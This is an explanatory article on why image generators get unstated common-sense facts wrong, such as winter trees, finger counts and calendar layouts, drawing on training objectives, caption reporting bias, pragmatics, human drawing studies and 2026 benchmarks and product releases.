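# Unstated Common-Sense Knowledge in Image Generators

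## How a prompt becomes an image and what it leaves unsaid

An image generator, or text-to-image model, produces a picture from a written description called a prompt. People use these systems for illustrations, posters, slides, product pictures and calendars. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), users of that company's products alone create 4 billion images a week.

Most prompts are short, and even a long one leaves out most of what ends up in the picture. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022) starts from the observation that any description of reasonable length omits a great deal of visual information. A prompt might not say what the surface of the carpet looks like, where the light is coming from, or what the person is using to cut the cake. The generator has to fill in these details, and usually more than one choice would fit the prompt,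 as when a carpet could be either wool or cotton.

Other omissions leave no such freedom. Someone who orders a drawing of a hand does not specify five fingers, but will still reject a drawing with six. An unstated fact here means something the picture must get right even though the prompt does not mention it. Image generators get some of these facts wrong, and several aspects of how they work can lead to such errors.

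### One prompt, step by step

*Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "a cherry tree in winter", for which the unassisted generator drew spring blossoms. Cherry trees are bare in winter, but the prompt does not include the word "bare", so that detail has to come from somewhere else.

Many current generators have three parts. One is a text encoder, a language model already trained on large amounts of text. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The numbers for "tree" depend on the words around it, so having "winter" in the prompt already changes them.

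The denoising network starts from random noise and changes it step by step into a picture. At each step, it takes in the numbers from the text encoder and the current state of the picture. It works on a compressed version of the picture, the latent, which saves a lot of computation. After the last step, a decoder expands the latent into pixels. Lens, a generator built for efficient training, takes 20 steps by default and 4 in its fast version (Microsoft Lens Team, *Lens*, 2026). Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different picture each time.

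The system never writes out what a cherry tree looks like in January at any point in this sequence. If the picture reflects that fact, the information came from the encoder's numbers and what the denoising network learned in training.

### What training rewards

The training material is a very large set of pictures with captions. In each round, the training program takes a picture's latent $x_0$, mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$, and has the network predict how to undo the mixing. With $\sigma$ for the share of noise, between 0 and 1, the mixture is

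$$x_\sigma = (1-\sigma)\,x_0 + \sigma\,\epsilon$$

and the network's output $v$, which depends on the mixture, on $\sigma$ and on the encoded caption $c$, should equal the difference between noise and picture. The penalty is the squared error:

$$\lVert v(x_\sigma, \sigma, c) - (\epsilon - x_0) \rVert^2$$

This method is called flow matching, and older diffusion models use a closely related one. To generate an image, the system runs the process in reverse, from pure noise at $\sigma = 1$ to a clean latent at $\sigma = 0$.

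Training rewards the network for closeness to the pictures that came with similar captions, so it favors accuracy only to the extent that those pictures are accurate. When several answers are possible, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is their average. At the first step the mixture is all noise and contains no information about the picture, so the best prediction points toward the average of all training pictures that fit the caption. If the training set has thousands of cherry trees in blossom and few in snow, and the network has not cleanly separated the two, the first steps will tend toward pink, and later steps will refine a blossoming tree. This explanation of the example is plausible but has not been demonstrated.

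A model's learned prior is its tendency to draw what was most common in its training pictures. A generator needs this prior to fill in details such as the carpet's texture and the direction of the light. But the prior can also lead it to draw the wrong trees, and *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* warns that filling in implied details can perpetuate social stereotypes.

Two other features of the objective matter for unstated facts. The penalty adds up errors over the whole latent, so a sixth finger adds only the error in the small patch it occupies, and a slightly wrong shade of background may add more. The network also learns the link between words and pictures from captions, which tend to omit the same things that prompts omit. The Lens team describes captions from the web as "often short, underspecified, and sometimes incorrect", and had a vision-language model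 (a language model that also takes in pictures) write a new caption, averaging about 109 words, for each of 800 million images. The captions described in the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) go further for some pictures by adding background knowledge that the image does not show. Still, the network can learn from a caption only what its writer thought worth mentioning, and few writers would mention the number of fingers on an ordinary hand.

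After training with this objective, developers have the generator produce pictures, score them with a separate model, and adjust the generator toward higher scores. The Qwen Team's scores include beauty, portrait quality and agreement with the prompt, and the Lens team lists consistency with real-world physical rules among its aims. A developer can therefore reward a correct fact directly at this stage, provided the scoring model can detect the error.

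### Language models before and inside the generator

The text encoder may be a capable language model. In Lens it is GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters, which could presumably describe a cherry tree in winter if asked. But the developers keep the encoder frozen while they train the denoising network, and they use it only to turn text into numbers. In *Think-Then-Generate*, Kou, Jin and colleagues (2026) call generators of this type "text-pixel mappers", which can handle literal descriptions but struggle when the prompt requires working out what the picture should show. In their example, the prompt "Holiday celebrating the birth of Jesus Christ" tends to produce a picture of Jesus rather than a Christmas celebration.

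One remedy is prompt rewriting, in which a language model expands the prompt to state what it implies before the generator draws anything. For the cherry tree, the rewrite adds bare branches, light snow and "no blossoms". The Lens team calls this standard practice, and its own system can use GPT-OSS to rewrite prompts. The same model also encodes the prompt without generating text, so it produces the word "bare" only when it rewrites.

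In reasoning mode, the system works through the request in text, sometimes with web search, before drawing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes its version, "thinking mode", which OpenAI added in April 2026. Developers using Google's Nano Banana 2.1 can set the amount of thinking to minimal, medium or high.

Both make it harder to know what a generator was responding to. In one of OpenAI's two interfaces for developers, the main language model revises the prompt automatically. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide gives the example of a request for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter, which the original leaves open, and makes both animals "cute and friendly", which nobody requested. Developers can look up the revised text, but a person who sees only the finished picture cannot tell whether the generator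 or the language model filled a gap.

In another family of systems, a multimodal language model, which handles both text and pictures, generates the image itself. Google built Gemini 3 Pro Image on its general model Gemini 3 Pro, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025). A model like this can return text and illustrations in a single response, such as the illustrated story of a monarch butterfly's life cycle in Google's *Nano Banana image generation* guide. Researchers call open models of this family "unified". In principle, this design makes it easier for unstated facts to reach the picture, because knowledge learned from text does not have to pass between separately trained parts. However, a model can still give the right answer in words and then draw something else.

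It is hard to tell which of the two families a commercial product belongs to, because the makers publish little about how their products work. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* reported that OpenAI would not say whether Images 2.0 uses diffusion, an autoregressive method (producing the picture piece by piece, the way a language model produces words) or a hybrid. Descriptions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image conflict. Kou and colleagues list it among the systems that use a language model as text encoder, whereas Google presents its image generation as native to Gemini. Explanations based on the three-part design therefore apply with confidence to the open models but only tentatively to these products.

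### Four kinds of unstated fact

Unstated facts are a mixed lot, and it helps to sort them by what a picture has to do to get them right.

- Fixed counts: a human hand has five fingers.
- Fixed order: the numerals on a clock face run clockwise from 1 to 12.
- Conventions of layout: on a monthly calendar each column belongs to one weekday, so if the 1st is a Tuesday, the 8th stands directly below it.
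- Physical or social consequences: a light bulb without electricity is dark, while the same bulb with electricity glows.

The learned prior affects these cases differently. Nearly every hand in the training pictures belongs to someone with five fingers, although photographs often hide one or two of them behind a cup or another hand. The most common case is also the correct one, so a wrong count needs some further explanation. For the unpowered bulb, the prior probably favors the wrong image, because people mostly photograph lit bulbs. The same applies to the cherry tree. In both cases, the condition in the prompt ("without electricity", "in winter") implies a result that differs from the usual picture.

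Order and layout are a different requirement because they depend on how the parts of an image relate to one another. A clock can be wrong even when each numeral is perfectly drawn, if the twelve numerals are misplaced relative to one another. A calendar is stricter, because once the first day of the month has its column, every other date has exactly one correct cell. Layout also depends on convention. American calendars usually start the week on Sunday and many European ones on Monday, so any month has at least two correct grids.

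Researchers often include more than the four kinds of knowledge above. *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule, for comparing models), also covers cultural knowledge and the rules of specialist domains. The four kinds are mostly things that any adult gets right without looking them up, whereas even a human illustrator can get a picture wrong when it needs specialist knowledge.

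### Requirements the prompt does state

A generator can also fail at something the prompt states explicitly. If the prompt is "a cherry tree in winter next to a red bench", leaving out the bench misses a stated requirement. An image that includes the bench but shows the tree in full blossom contains everything the prompt mentions, yet gets an unstated fact wrong about when cherry trees bloom. *KnowVis* makes the same distinction, noting that a model may produce an attractive, realistic picture that matches the prompt's wording but contradicts the background knowledge needed to interpret it.

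The same mistake can be a failure of unstated knowledge or a failure to follow instructions, depending on the prompt's wording. If the prompt is "a cherry tree in winter with bare branches and no blossoms" and the blossoms appear anyway, the generator has failed to follow an instruction, and the error is no longer evidence about unstated knowledge. Prompt rewriting deliberately turns facts the user left unstated into explicit requirements, so the generator only has to follow them.

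### Three possible causes of an error

When an unstated fact comes out wrong, there are three places to look for the cause.

The system may not have learned that cherry trees have bare branches in winter, either because nothing in its training connected the two or because the connection was too weak.

The system may contain a fact but not apply it, so that it could state the fact in words yet not use it in the drawing. This is easy to imagine with a frozen encoder, where the language model may contain the fact while the numbers it passes on do not lead the denoising network to draw bare branches. Describing the fact as not applied is more useful than saying the denoising network lacks it, though both fit, because the knowledge is already somewhere in the system and the remedy is to get it to that network.

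A generator may also apply a fact but be unable to draw the result. For example, it may have a complete and correct list of dates for a month but be unable to place 31 small numerals in a grid without smudging or repeating some. This problem is unlikely to explain errors in drawing a bare tree, but it could well explain errors in hands, clocks and calendars.

The Qwen Team uses a similar division to decide how to repair its own model. The team adds training data when the model lacks knowledge, and improves the prompt rewriter when the model has the ability but misreads the request. The remaining category, unlike the one above, covers failures that the team attributes to insufficient reinforcement learning (the later training stage with scored pictures). The picture alone isn't enough to tell whether knowledge is missing, so the team's system searches its data for similar examples and checks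 whether they are scarce.

A single wrong picture doesn't show what caused the error. If an image generator draws a cherry tree in blossom when the tree should be bare, it may never have learned about bare cherry trees, may have learned about them but not used that knowledge, or may have used it but failed to draw one. The error could also be due to chance, since different random noise might have produced a bare tree.

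Further trials can narrow down the causes. If adding "bare branches, no blossoms" to the prompt reliably fixes the picture, the generator can draw such a tree, and the system either lacked the fact or failed to apply it. Asking the system's language model about the fact in text can help distinguish between those two. If the picture is still wrong with the fact written out, the problem is more likely to be in the drawing, but the generator may also have ignored the added words, as it might ignore a request for a red bench.

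## The argument from what a human illustrator knows

When a generator puts blossoms on a cherry tree in winter, it is natural to object that a human illustrator would have drawn bare branches without any instruction. The objection contains an argument about the cause of the error. With "brief" for the description a client gives an illustrator, it has four steps:

1. A brief underdetermines the picture. Many pictures fit its words, and some of those are wrong.
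2. The client and the illustrator share background knowledge, so the client can leave a lot out.
3. The illustrator fills the gaps from that knowledge.
4. A generator that fills a gap wrongly therefore lacks the knowledge or does not use it.

*A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, 2022) is an early example of this reasoning about image models. Marcus and his co-authors gave OpenAI's generator fourteen prompts and looked at ten images for each. One prompt was "An old man is talking to his parents". It doesn't state that the parents must be older than the man, and none of the ten images showed them as older. The researchers counted this as a failure of common sense. DALL-E 2 is long out of date, but people still infer missing knowledge from wrong pictures in the same way.

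The first three steps hold for a limited class of facts. The fourth needs extra conditions before it follows.

### What a brief leaves out

*The limits of expressibility* (Recanati, 2002) describes the philosopher John Searle's example of a customer who orders a steak with fried potatoes. The customer assumes that the waiter will not deliver the meal to his house, encase it in concrete or stuff it into his pockets. The order mentions none of this, yet a waiter who brought a steak in concrete would not have fulfilled it. Searle made the same point with the verb "cut". Someone who is told to cut the grass and stabs it with a knife has not done what was asked, nor has someone who is told to cut a cake and uses a lawnmower, although "cut" has its ordinary meaning both times. An illustrator has to know which tool to draw, because the word "cut" does not specify one.

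Recanati notes that these assumptions are endless, and that spelling one out brings in more. If the customer adds that the steak should come on a plate, he is assuming that the plate will be clean and the right way up. *The Background of Meaning* (Searle, 1980) concludes that the meaning of a sentence generally applies only against a background of assumptions and practices that cannot themselves be represented as part of that meaning.

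Jerrold Katz disagreed with Searle, holding that a speaker could in principle always find a longer sentence that made everything explicit. Searle's earlier work contains a similar principle, which Recanati finds hard to reconcile with the later view. The illustrator argument does not depend on who is right, because real briefs leave things out on either view. Katz also thought that people rely on context to be much briefer than they could be. The dispute matters more for prompt rewriting. If Searle is right, a language model can add any particular fact to a prompt, such as "no blossoms", but it can never add all of them, and the generator still has to supply the rest from its training.

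Grice's (1975) account of conversation may explain why a client would leave out a fact that takes only three words to state. In *Logic and Conversation*, he described conversation as a cooperative activity in which people expect each other to give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. He compared this to mending a car, where if I need four screws, I expect my helper to hand me four, rather than two or six. Grice had doubts about the "no more" half, since surplus information might only waste time, but he also saw that such information can mislead, because the listener may look for a point in it. A client who orders "a hand with five fingers" might leave the illustrator wondering whether the picture is for a counting book.

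### What the client and the illustrator share

For the client to judge what is surplus, she needs an idea of what the illustrator already knows. Linguists and psychologists call the information that people take themselves to share *common ground*, a term that Grice brought into the study of language use in his 1967 lectures, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*. The psychologist Herbert Clark gives an exact definition in *Common Ground*, a chapter of his book *Using Language* (1996). A proposition $p$ is common ground for a community $C$ if and only if there is some basis $b$ such that:

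- every member of $C$ has information that $b$ holds;
- $b$ indicates to every member that every member has that information;
- $b$ indicates to the members that $p$.

In the cherry tree example, $p$ is that cherry trees are bare in winter, and $b$ could be the evident fact that the client and the illustrator both grew up somewhere with cold winters.

Some common ground is personal and comes from shared experience, as when a client who has worked with an illustrator for years asks for "the same dog as last time". Most of what matters here is communal, which means people infer it from the groups they belong to. The widest group is everyone, and Clark suggests that people anywhere assume others know the basic facts of nature, such as that objects fall and animals need food. Other knowledge is shared within a nation or a profession. The unstated facts in this subject are spread across these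 groups. Almost everyone knows how many fingers a hand has, but a calendar that starts on Sunday is an American habit, and someone from the tropics may never have seen a cherry tree in January. The second step of the argument therefore holds for some facts and some pairs of people but not others.

Clients can also misjudge what an illustrator knows. Clark describes an experiment by Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss in which students at Columbia University estimated how many of their fellow students could identify fifteen public figures from pictures. Their estimates correlated strongly with the true rates (0.95). But the students who could name General Alexander Haig, about half of them, thought him much easier to identify than the others did. An eye surgeon who commissions a diagram might similarly leave out something that only eye surgeons know, and the resulting error would not be evidence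 that the illustrator lacked common sense.

An illustrator who is unsure can ask. The entry on common ground in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example from a recorded conversation in which Roger stumbles over a question about whether Nina and her husband have a car, and she checks that she has understood ("Have a car?") before she answers. People keep checking until they understand each other well enough for their purpose. Illustrators do this with questions and rough sketches, so they don't rely only on background knowledge to fill gaps, although the third step implies that they do. I don't think this weakens the argument much.

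Illustrators mostly ask clients about undecided details, such as whether a carpet is wool or cotton, and never about how many fingers to draw.

Image generators don't fit this account well. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry notes that chatbots belong to no cultural community except the speakers of a language, so a user cannot infer what one knows from its job or home town. Much the same is true of a generator. By Clark's definition, it may have no common ground with its user at all, since each party must have information about what information the other has. The argument doesn't depend on common ground, because a correct picture requires only that the generator use the right fact. Users leave the same things unsaid with or without common ground, since, according to the entry, people treat an artificial agent as if it were a real one of an unusual kind.

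### Why captions omit what prompts omit

Caption writers also leave out what their readers can supply, and generators learn from captions. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) uses the term *reporting bias* for the mismatch between how common something is and how often people write about it. In roughly a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared about 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 0.7 million. A program that extracted general facts from text arrived nearly a million times at the claim that people can have eyes, but fewer than 1,600 times at the same claim about spleens. People write "a man with one leg" and "a blue pencil" because readers would otherwise assume two legs and a yellow pencil.

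Captions have the same bias. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) estimated its size using 500 very thoroughly labeled photographs. The average photograph had 8.04 main objects, and the average caption mentioned 2.7 of them.

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) examines how often captions in several training sets convey four kinds of fact about a picture: positions, counts, negations and order in time. The researchers searched the captions for keywords, then checked samples by hand to see how many really conveyed such a fact. For LAION-2B, a very large set of captioned images from the web, they estimated 1.7% for counts, 0.2% for order in time, and 0.1% each for positions and negations. Following Grice, they explain that people leave out what seems obvious. Someone captioning a photograph of a boy throwing a ball, for example,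 wouldn't normally add that the ball will come down.

They also tested whether people leave these facts out by choice or because they are hard to put into words. Volunteers captioned the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from COCO, a widely used caption set, 2 captions contained a negation and 2 mentioned order in time. When the instructions asked for all four kinds of fact, 52 contained a negation and 44 mentioned order in time. Asking for longer captions without naming the kinds of fact only added more of what people already tended to mention. The long machine-written captions that developers now use may not fill these gaps either. Kamath and colleagues found the same omissions in captions by GPT-4, which also got some counts and positions wrong.

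The effect on drawing is less certain, because Kamath and colleagues tested models that interpret pictures. Versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, did not get better at positions or order in time with more data and parameters, and improved only slightly at negation. These results are closely relevant to early generators such as DALL-E 2, which converted each prompt into a CLIP representation before drawing, as *A Friendly Face* (2023) describes. They are less relevant to generators whose text encoder is a large language model. Kamath and colleagues also tried adding the missing information. Extra training on data in which 39% of examples involved counting raised one model's counting score from 49.8 to 54.4, while the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7. More explicit captions seem to help, but most of the gap to human performance remained in this small experiment.

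A good objection to blaming captions is that a generator also learns from the pictures. A great many photographs show that a hand has five fingers, even though hardly any caption mentions it. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge a similar case with color. People write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana", yet models that learn from images handle colors well, because yellow looks much the same on any object. A scene before a game looks nothing like a scene before an exam, so a model cannot learn the meaning of "before" as easily.

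In 2022, Marcus and colleagues asked DALL-E 2 for a man standing in the shadow of a maple tree in New England on a late afternoon in January. They had expected the season to be difficult, but the system correctly drew the maple without leaves, a detail not stated in the prompt. However, none of the ten images put the man in the tree's shadow, which the prompt had specified. The system may have drawn a bare maple because photographs of New England in January show bare trees whether or not the captions mention it. Photographs of old men with their parents are rare, which may be why the same system failed when asked for one. Both explanations are guesses, as OpenAI had not released the training set.

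Text can also convey a fact that nobody states. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "The tree had no branches" would be odd to write unless trees usually had them, and that "Both my legs hurt" presupposes two legs. A language model that has read enough such sentences can learn the general facts they imply.

Reporting bias is therefore a plausible cause of an error when captions omit the fact and the matching pictures rarely show it. It is a poor explanation for a hand drawn with six fingers, and it is little help in determining whether a system that includes a capable language model lacks a fact or fails to apply it.

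### What people get wrong when they draw

The argument assumes that a person would get the picture right, which critics of generators seldom check. The author of Do the Math's 2024 blog post *Can't Spell Fail Without AI* marvels at how badly a generator handled scenes that "a 4-year-old would have little trouble picturing". One was a man sawing off the branch he is standing on, which the generator failed to produce in several dozen attempts. But picturing a scene is much easier than drawing it, and few four-year-olds could draw that one. Most of the failures in the post also concern arrangements that the prompt did state. An exception is a set of country roads on which the signs on both sides face the viewer, when those for oncoming traffic should face away.

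Adults can see an object all their lives without learning how its parts fit together. In *The Science of Cycology* (2006), the psychologist Rebecca Lawson tested people's knowledge of bicycles. Many made serious mistakes, such as running the chain around both wheels. Poor drawing skills don't fully explain these mistakes, because people also made mistakes when they only had to choose the correct picture from several.

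People also overestimate how much of this knowledge they have. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zippers and flush toilets, then to explain step by step how they worked. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it much weaker for plain facts and for procedures.

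These studies weaken the illustrator argument when it is applied to mechanisms, but leave it mostly intact for fingers and winter trees. It is ordinary for an adult to draw a bicycle with an impossible frame, but it would be surprising if an adult who meant to draw a normal hand gave it six fingers, even in a crude drawing. For cases in between, "any illustrator would know that" is a claim about people that needs testing, and a benchmark without a human baseline doesn't test it.

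Professional illustrators don't draw a bicycle from memory. They find a photograph or go and look at a real bicycle, and they check the drawing before the client sees it. Even with a bicycle in front of them, Lawson's participants made some mistakes, though fewer than without one. Generators can also work from a reference image, and researchers have tested how this affects their images of clocks.

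### Which comparison is fair

The right comparison depends on the question. If the question is whether a generator has a fact and applies it, the closest human equivalent is a person drawing from memory. The generator should work from the bare prompt, with no prompt rewriting or reasoning mode. Only the content should count, so a stick-figure hand with five fingers is correct. The person still has an advantage, because she can count the fingers on the paper and erase an extra one, whereas a generator working in a single pass cannot correct the finished image.

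Someone deciding whether to use a system for real work should compare the full system, including web search and reference images, with a professional who has references and time to check. A wrong calendar from a system with web search is harder to excuse, because the system could have looked up the dates. It is also harder to diagnose, because the error may have come from the search, the rewritten prompt or the drawing.

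Mixing the two comparisons distorts the result. A single-pass generator looks worse than it should when compared with a professional who has a folder of photographs, and a system with web search looks better than it should when compared with someone drawing a bicycle from memory.

The number of attempts also matters. Marcus and colleagues tried 14 prompts and looked at ten images for each. At least one image was fully correct for 5 of the prompts, but no prompt had ten correct images. They argued that the best image is a reasonable measure if a graphic artist will choose from the set, but that safety-critical uses require a much higher standard. Professional illustrators discard sketches too, but they recognize the bad ones themselves, whereas a user who has to pick out the one hand with five fingers is supplying knowledge that the generator lacks.

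These conditions make the fourth step defensible. If a generator repeatedly gets a fact wrong that ordinary adults get right from memory, but draws it correctly once the prompt states it, then the generator probably lacks the fact or does not apply it. The winter cherry tree could meet both conditions, at least for people who know cold winters. The bicycle fails the first condition. A calendar is a mixed case because most adults would have to look up the weekday on which a month begins, but could then number the rest of the grid without help.

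## Reports from everyday use, with calendars as the main case

Calendars turn up in complaints on user forums, perhaps because most people can spot a bad one at a glance. JoCraig's *AI image generator*, an undated thread on the forum of the e-learning software company Articulate, includes a complaint from a user who wanted a picture of a 2025 wall calendar in English. Although the user had listed the months in the prompt, the generator drew them out of order, repeated some, and put some in other languages. It also numbered the days in a month starting from 2, 4 or 7. Making the prompt more specific didn't help.

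Only some of these errors concern unstated facts. The prompt listed the months and asked for English, so a repeated month or a foreign name is a failure to follow instructions. But the user probably didn't specify that a month begins with 1, since hardly anyone would. The generator may have started months on the wrong number because it left out the short first row. Most months begin partway through a week, so their first full row starts with a number from 2 to 7. This is a guess, and a generator that placed numerals at random would sometimes produce the same result.

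Bollmann (2026), in *days of the week are spelled incorrectly on a calendar*, described a similar problem on Adobe's forum. Bollmann wanted a video of a calendar flipping to Sunday, June 11, 2023, but the generator misspelled the weekdays and put Sunday in the middle of the week, even though the prompt asked for it at the beginning. Bollmann wanted a refund of the credits for four failed attempts. The only reply recommended a calendar template in Adobe Express, a design program. This is sensible advice for anyone who needs a calendar, because the generator no longer has to lay out the grid. The case is weaker evidence about still pictures, because a video generator also has to keep the page consistent from frame to frame.

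Posts like these show that an error occurs, but not how often. People write about failures, and nobody knows how many other users got a good calendar and said nothing. OpenAI's users make 4 billion images a week, so even one error per million images would produce 4,000 bad images. A lack of complaints would be just as hard to interpret, since people who switch to a template may never say why.

The cause is also unclear from the posts, because neither user quoted the full prompt or named the model, and a language model may have rewritten the prompt before the image was generated. Published tests of how late-2026 generators draw calendars are hard to find, and Bollmann's post, from May, is fairly recent by comparison.

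### A correct page for February 2027

Suppose the prompt is "a calendar page for February 2027, with the week starting on Monday". To draw it correctly, the system needs the length of the month and the weekday of the 1st, and the prompt gives neither. February 2027 has 28 days because 2027 is not a leap year. January 1, 2027 is a Friday, and January's 31 days make four weeks and three days, so February 1 is a Monday.

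Twenty-eight days starting on a Monday exactly fill four rows of seven. A correct page therefore meets these constraints:

- The heading is "February 2027".
- The seven columns run from Monday to Sunday.
- The grid has four rows and no blank cells.
- Each number from 1 to 28 appears once, and there is no 29, 30 or 31.
- The 1 is in the top left cell. Each later date is one cell to the right of the date before it, or at the left end of the next row if that date was a Sunday.

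The same rule works for any month. If $s$ is the number of blank cells before the 1st, date $d$ belongs in

$$\text{row } \left\lfloor \frac{d+s-1}{7} \right\rfloor + 1, \qquad \text{column } \big((d+s-1) \bmod 7\big) + 1$$

Here $s = 0$, so the 17th goes in row 3, column 3, which is a Wednesday. If the user wants the week to start on Sunday, $s = 1$. The page then has one blank cell at the start, and the 28th is alone in a fifth row.

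The learned prior probably makes the correct Monday-first page harder to generate. Eleven of the twelve months have 30 or 31 days, and almost every calendar page has blank cells. On a Monday-first calendar, February 2027 has no blank cells, which last happened in February 2021 and will next happen in February 2038. A generator that draws a typical month is likely to add a fifth row and number the days past 28.

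The kind of mistake hints at its cause. If the dates run correctly from 1 to 28 but wrongly start under Tuesday, the system can evidently draw a calendar, but it either has the wrong weekday or didn't use the right one. A February with 30 days suggests the system defaulted to a typical month length. If there are two 17ths and a smudge where the 18th should be, the fault is more likely in the drawing.

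A user could write all the constraints into the prompt, but this takes more text than one might expect. *GSM8K-V* (2025), a benchmark that presents school math problems as pictures, contains a written description of a July calendar. The description gives the letters above the seven columns, the number of rows, and the positions of the 1st (third cell of the first row) and the 31st (fifth cell of the fifth row), which agree with the formula for $s = 2$. However, it describes the five rows as "full", when 4 of the 35 cells have to be blank. It leaves out that the dates in between run from left to right, presumably because its writer took that for granted.

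### How small errors add up

Calendars are also unforgiving because every date matters. A lawn with a few odd blades of grass is still a lawn, but a February with two 17ths is useless as a calendar. Suppose a generator gets each date cell right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that a whole February is right is

$$0.99^{28} \approx 0.75$$

and for a calendar of all 365 days it is

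$$0.99^{365} \approx 0.026$$

At those odds, a user would need about 39 attempts on average to get one correct year on a single sheet. Making each month separately and redoing only the bad ones would be much quicker, taking about 16 images in total. Either way, the user would have to check every date. The generator would need to get about 99.8% of cells right for a full-year sheet to be correct even half the time.

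The independence assumption is only for illustration, because calendar errors tend to occur together. If the 1 is in the wrong column and the rest follow in sequence, all 28 dates are wrong. With the same 99% accuracy per cell, the chance of a perfect February could range from 72%, if no page has more than one wrong cell, to 99%, if all the cells fail together. For the full year, the range is 0 to 99%. Testers therefore have to score whole pages to find out how often a generator draws a correct calendar. The 99% is also assumed, not measured, and the real figure may be lower on a full-year sheet, where the numerals are much smaller.

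### Charts and receipts

Other everyday pictures also have parts that must agree with each other. The slices of a pie chart should add up to 100%, and the total on a receipt should match the items. In *ImagenWorld*, Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues (2026) had people rate many generated pictures, including charts and receipts.

The benchmark has 3,600 tasks. Half involve creating a new picture and half involve editing an existing one, either from text alone or with one or more reference images. The tasks are split evenly among six subjects: artworks, photorealistic images, information graphics, textual graphics, computer graphics and screenshots. The researchers tested 14 models, but only four could do every kind of task.

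Three people independently rated each image on four criteria: relevance to the prompt, visual appeal, coherence and freedom from visible flaws. They also marked the objects and regions that lowered their scores. Coherence is the criterion most closely related to unstated facts. The researchers' examples of incoherence include a chart titled "growth" whose values fall, and a figure labeled "Parts of a Flower" that shows the anatomy of a tree.

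On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was about 0.78 for artworks and photorealistic images but about 0.55 for screenshots and information graphics. The score for coherence alone was 0.82 for photorealistic images and 0.59 for information graphics. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues report frequent numerical inconsistencies in charts and similar pictures, such as pie charts that do not sum to 100 and receipts with the wrong total. They also often found legends that did not match the plotted data.

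This is better evidence than forum posts because the researchers chose the tasks in advance and scored the successes as well as the failures. But the scores are averages of ratings, so we can't work out from them what share of the pie charts were wrong. The raters also agreed less about coherence (rank correlation 0.50) than about relevance to the prompt (0.67), possibly because a wrong total is easy to miss unless you add up the items. The models are also old. OpenAI has since replaced the strongest overall, GPT-Image-1, several times.

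Unlike the winter cherry tree, the receipts don't require further knowledge of the world. When a prompt lists the items but not the total, the total follows by addition. A capable language model can add up a short receipt, so in a system that contains one, a wrong total more likely means that the system never did the sum before drawing, or that it did the sum and then drew the wrong digits.

Prompt rewriting can deal with the first of these problems. *Lens* lets its rewriter do simple arithmetic when a picture needs it, such as calculating the remaining category of a chart. If a user gives three of four shares as 40, 30 and 20 percent, the rewriter can fill in 10 percent. *Lens* also instructs the rewriter not to invent missing data, and to put "N/A" where the chart needs a value that the user left out. The generator still has to draw the slices in the right proportions.

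Training data can help with the drawing itself. In the ImagenWorld tests, Qwen-Image did better on textual graphics than the other models, including the commercial ones. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues attribute this to its developers' use of synthetic training pictures that contained a lot of text and had increasingly complex layouts.

### What changed during 2026

OpenAI released Images 2.0 in April 2026, claiming in its system card "significantly enhanced world knowledge" and better handling of instructions and dense text. Thinking mode is the most relevant change for calendars, because it lets the system work out that February 1, 2027 is a Monday before it draws anything. The picture can still be wrong, and researchers have tested this by comparing generators with and without reasoning.

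According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation*, only paying users could get the extended outputs with thinking at launch. Two people could therefore give the same product the same prompt and get pictures made in different ways, which makes user reports harder to compare. The Decoder also asked for a horse riding an astronaut, both with and without thinking, and was pleased with both results. That prompt states several times which of the two is the rider, so it tests how well the model follows instructions.

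In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed more accurate content in images that include real-world information, and better handling of complex layouts. Both would help with calendars, but the announcement has no figures for either. In November, OpenAI emphasized speed, animated GIFs and more precise editing for Images 2.6.

Google made similar claims. In February, *Nano Banana 2* (Raisinghani, 2026) announced the model of that name, promising "advanced world knowledge". Its successor, Nano Banana 2.1, is Google's current model. *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that Google began moving its image editor, Google Pics, to the new version on November 16. The stated improvements are more realistic images, more precise edits and cleaner text.

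"World knowledge" could cover both famous landmarks and leap years, so these claims are difficult to check against any particular unstated fact. Google DeepMind is more specific about the limitations of Nano Banana 2. It warns that the model can struggle with spelling and fine details. It separately warns that the model may get facts wrong in infographics, diagrams and complex data, and tells users to always verify such images. The first warning roughly corresponds to failing to draw a result and the second to lacking or not applying a fact, and a calendar can have both problems.

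Tests by other companies suggest that pictures have improved, although these companies often have something to sell. Everypixel, which offers several of the leading models through its own app, ran a blind comparison in August 2026. Rebules (2026) reports in *Best AI Image Models 2026* that 13 production professionals made 863 choices between pairs of images across 48 commercial scenes. The images came from three generators and real photographs. OpenAI's GPT Image 2, the model behind Images 2.0, ranked above the photographs overall, but the difference was not statistically clear when the evaluators compared the two directly.

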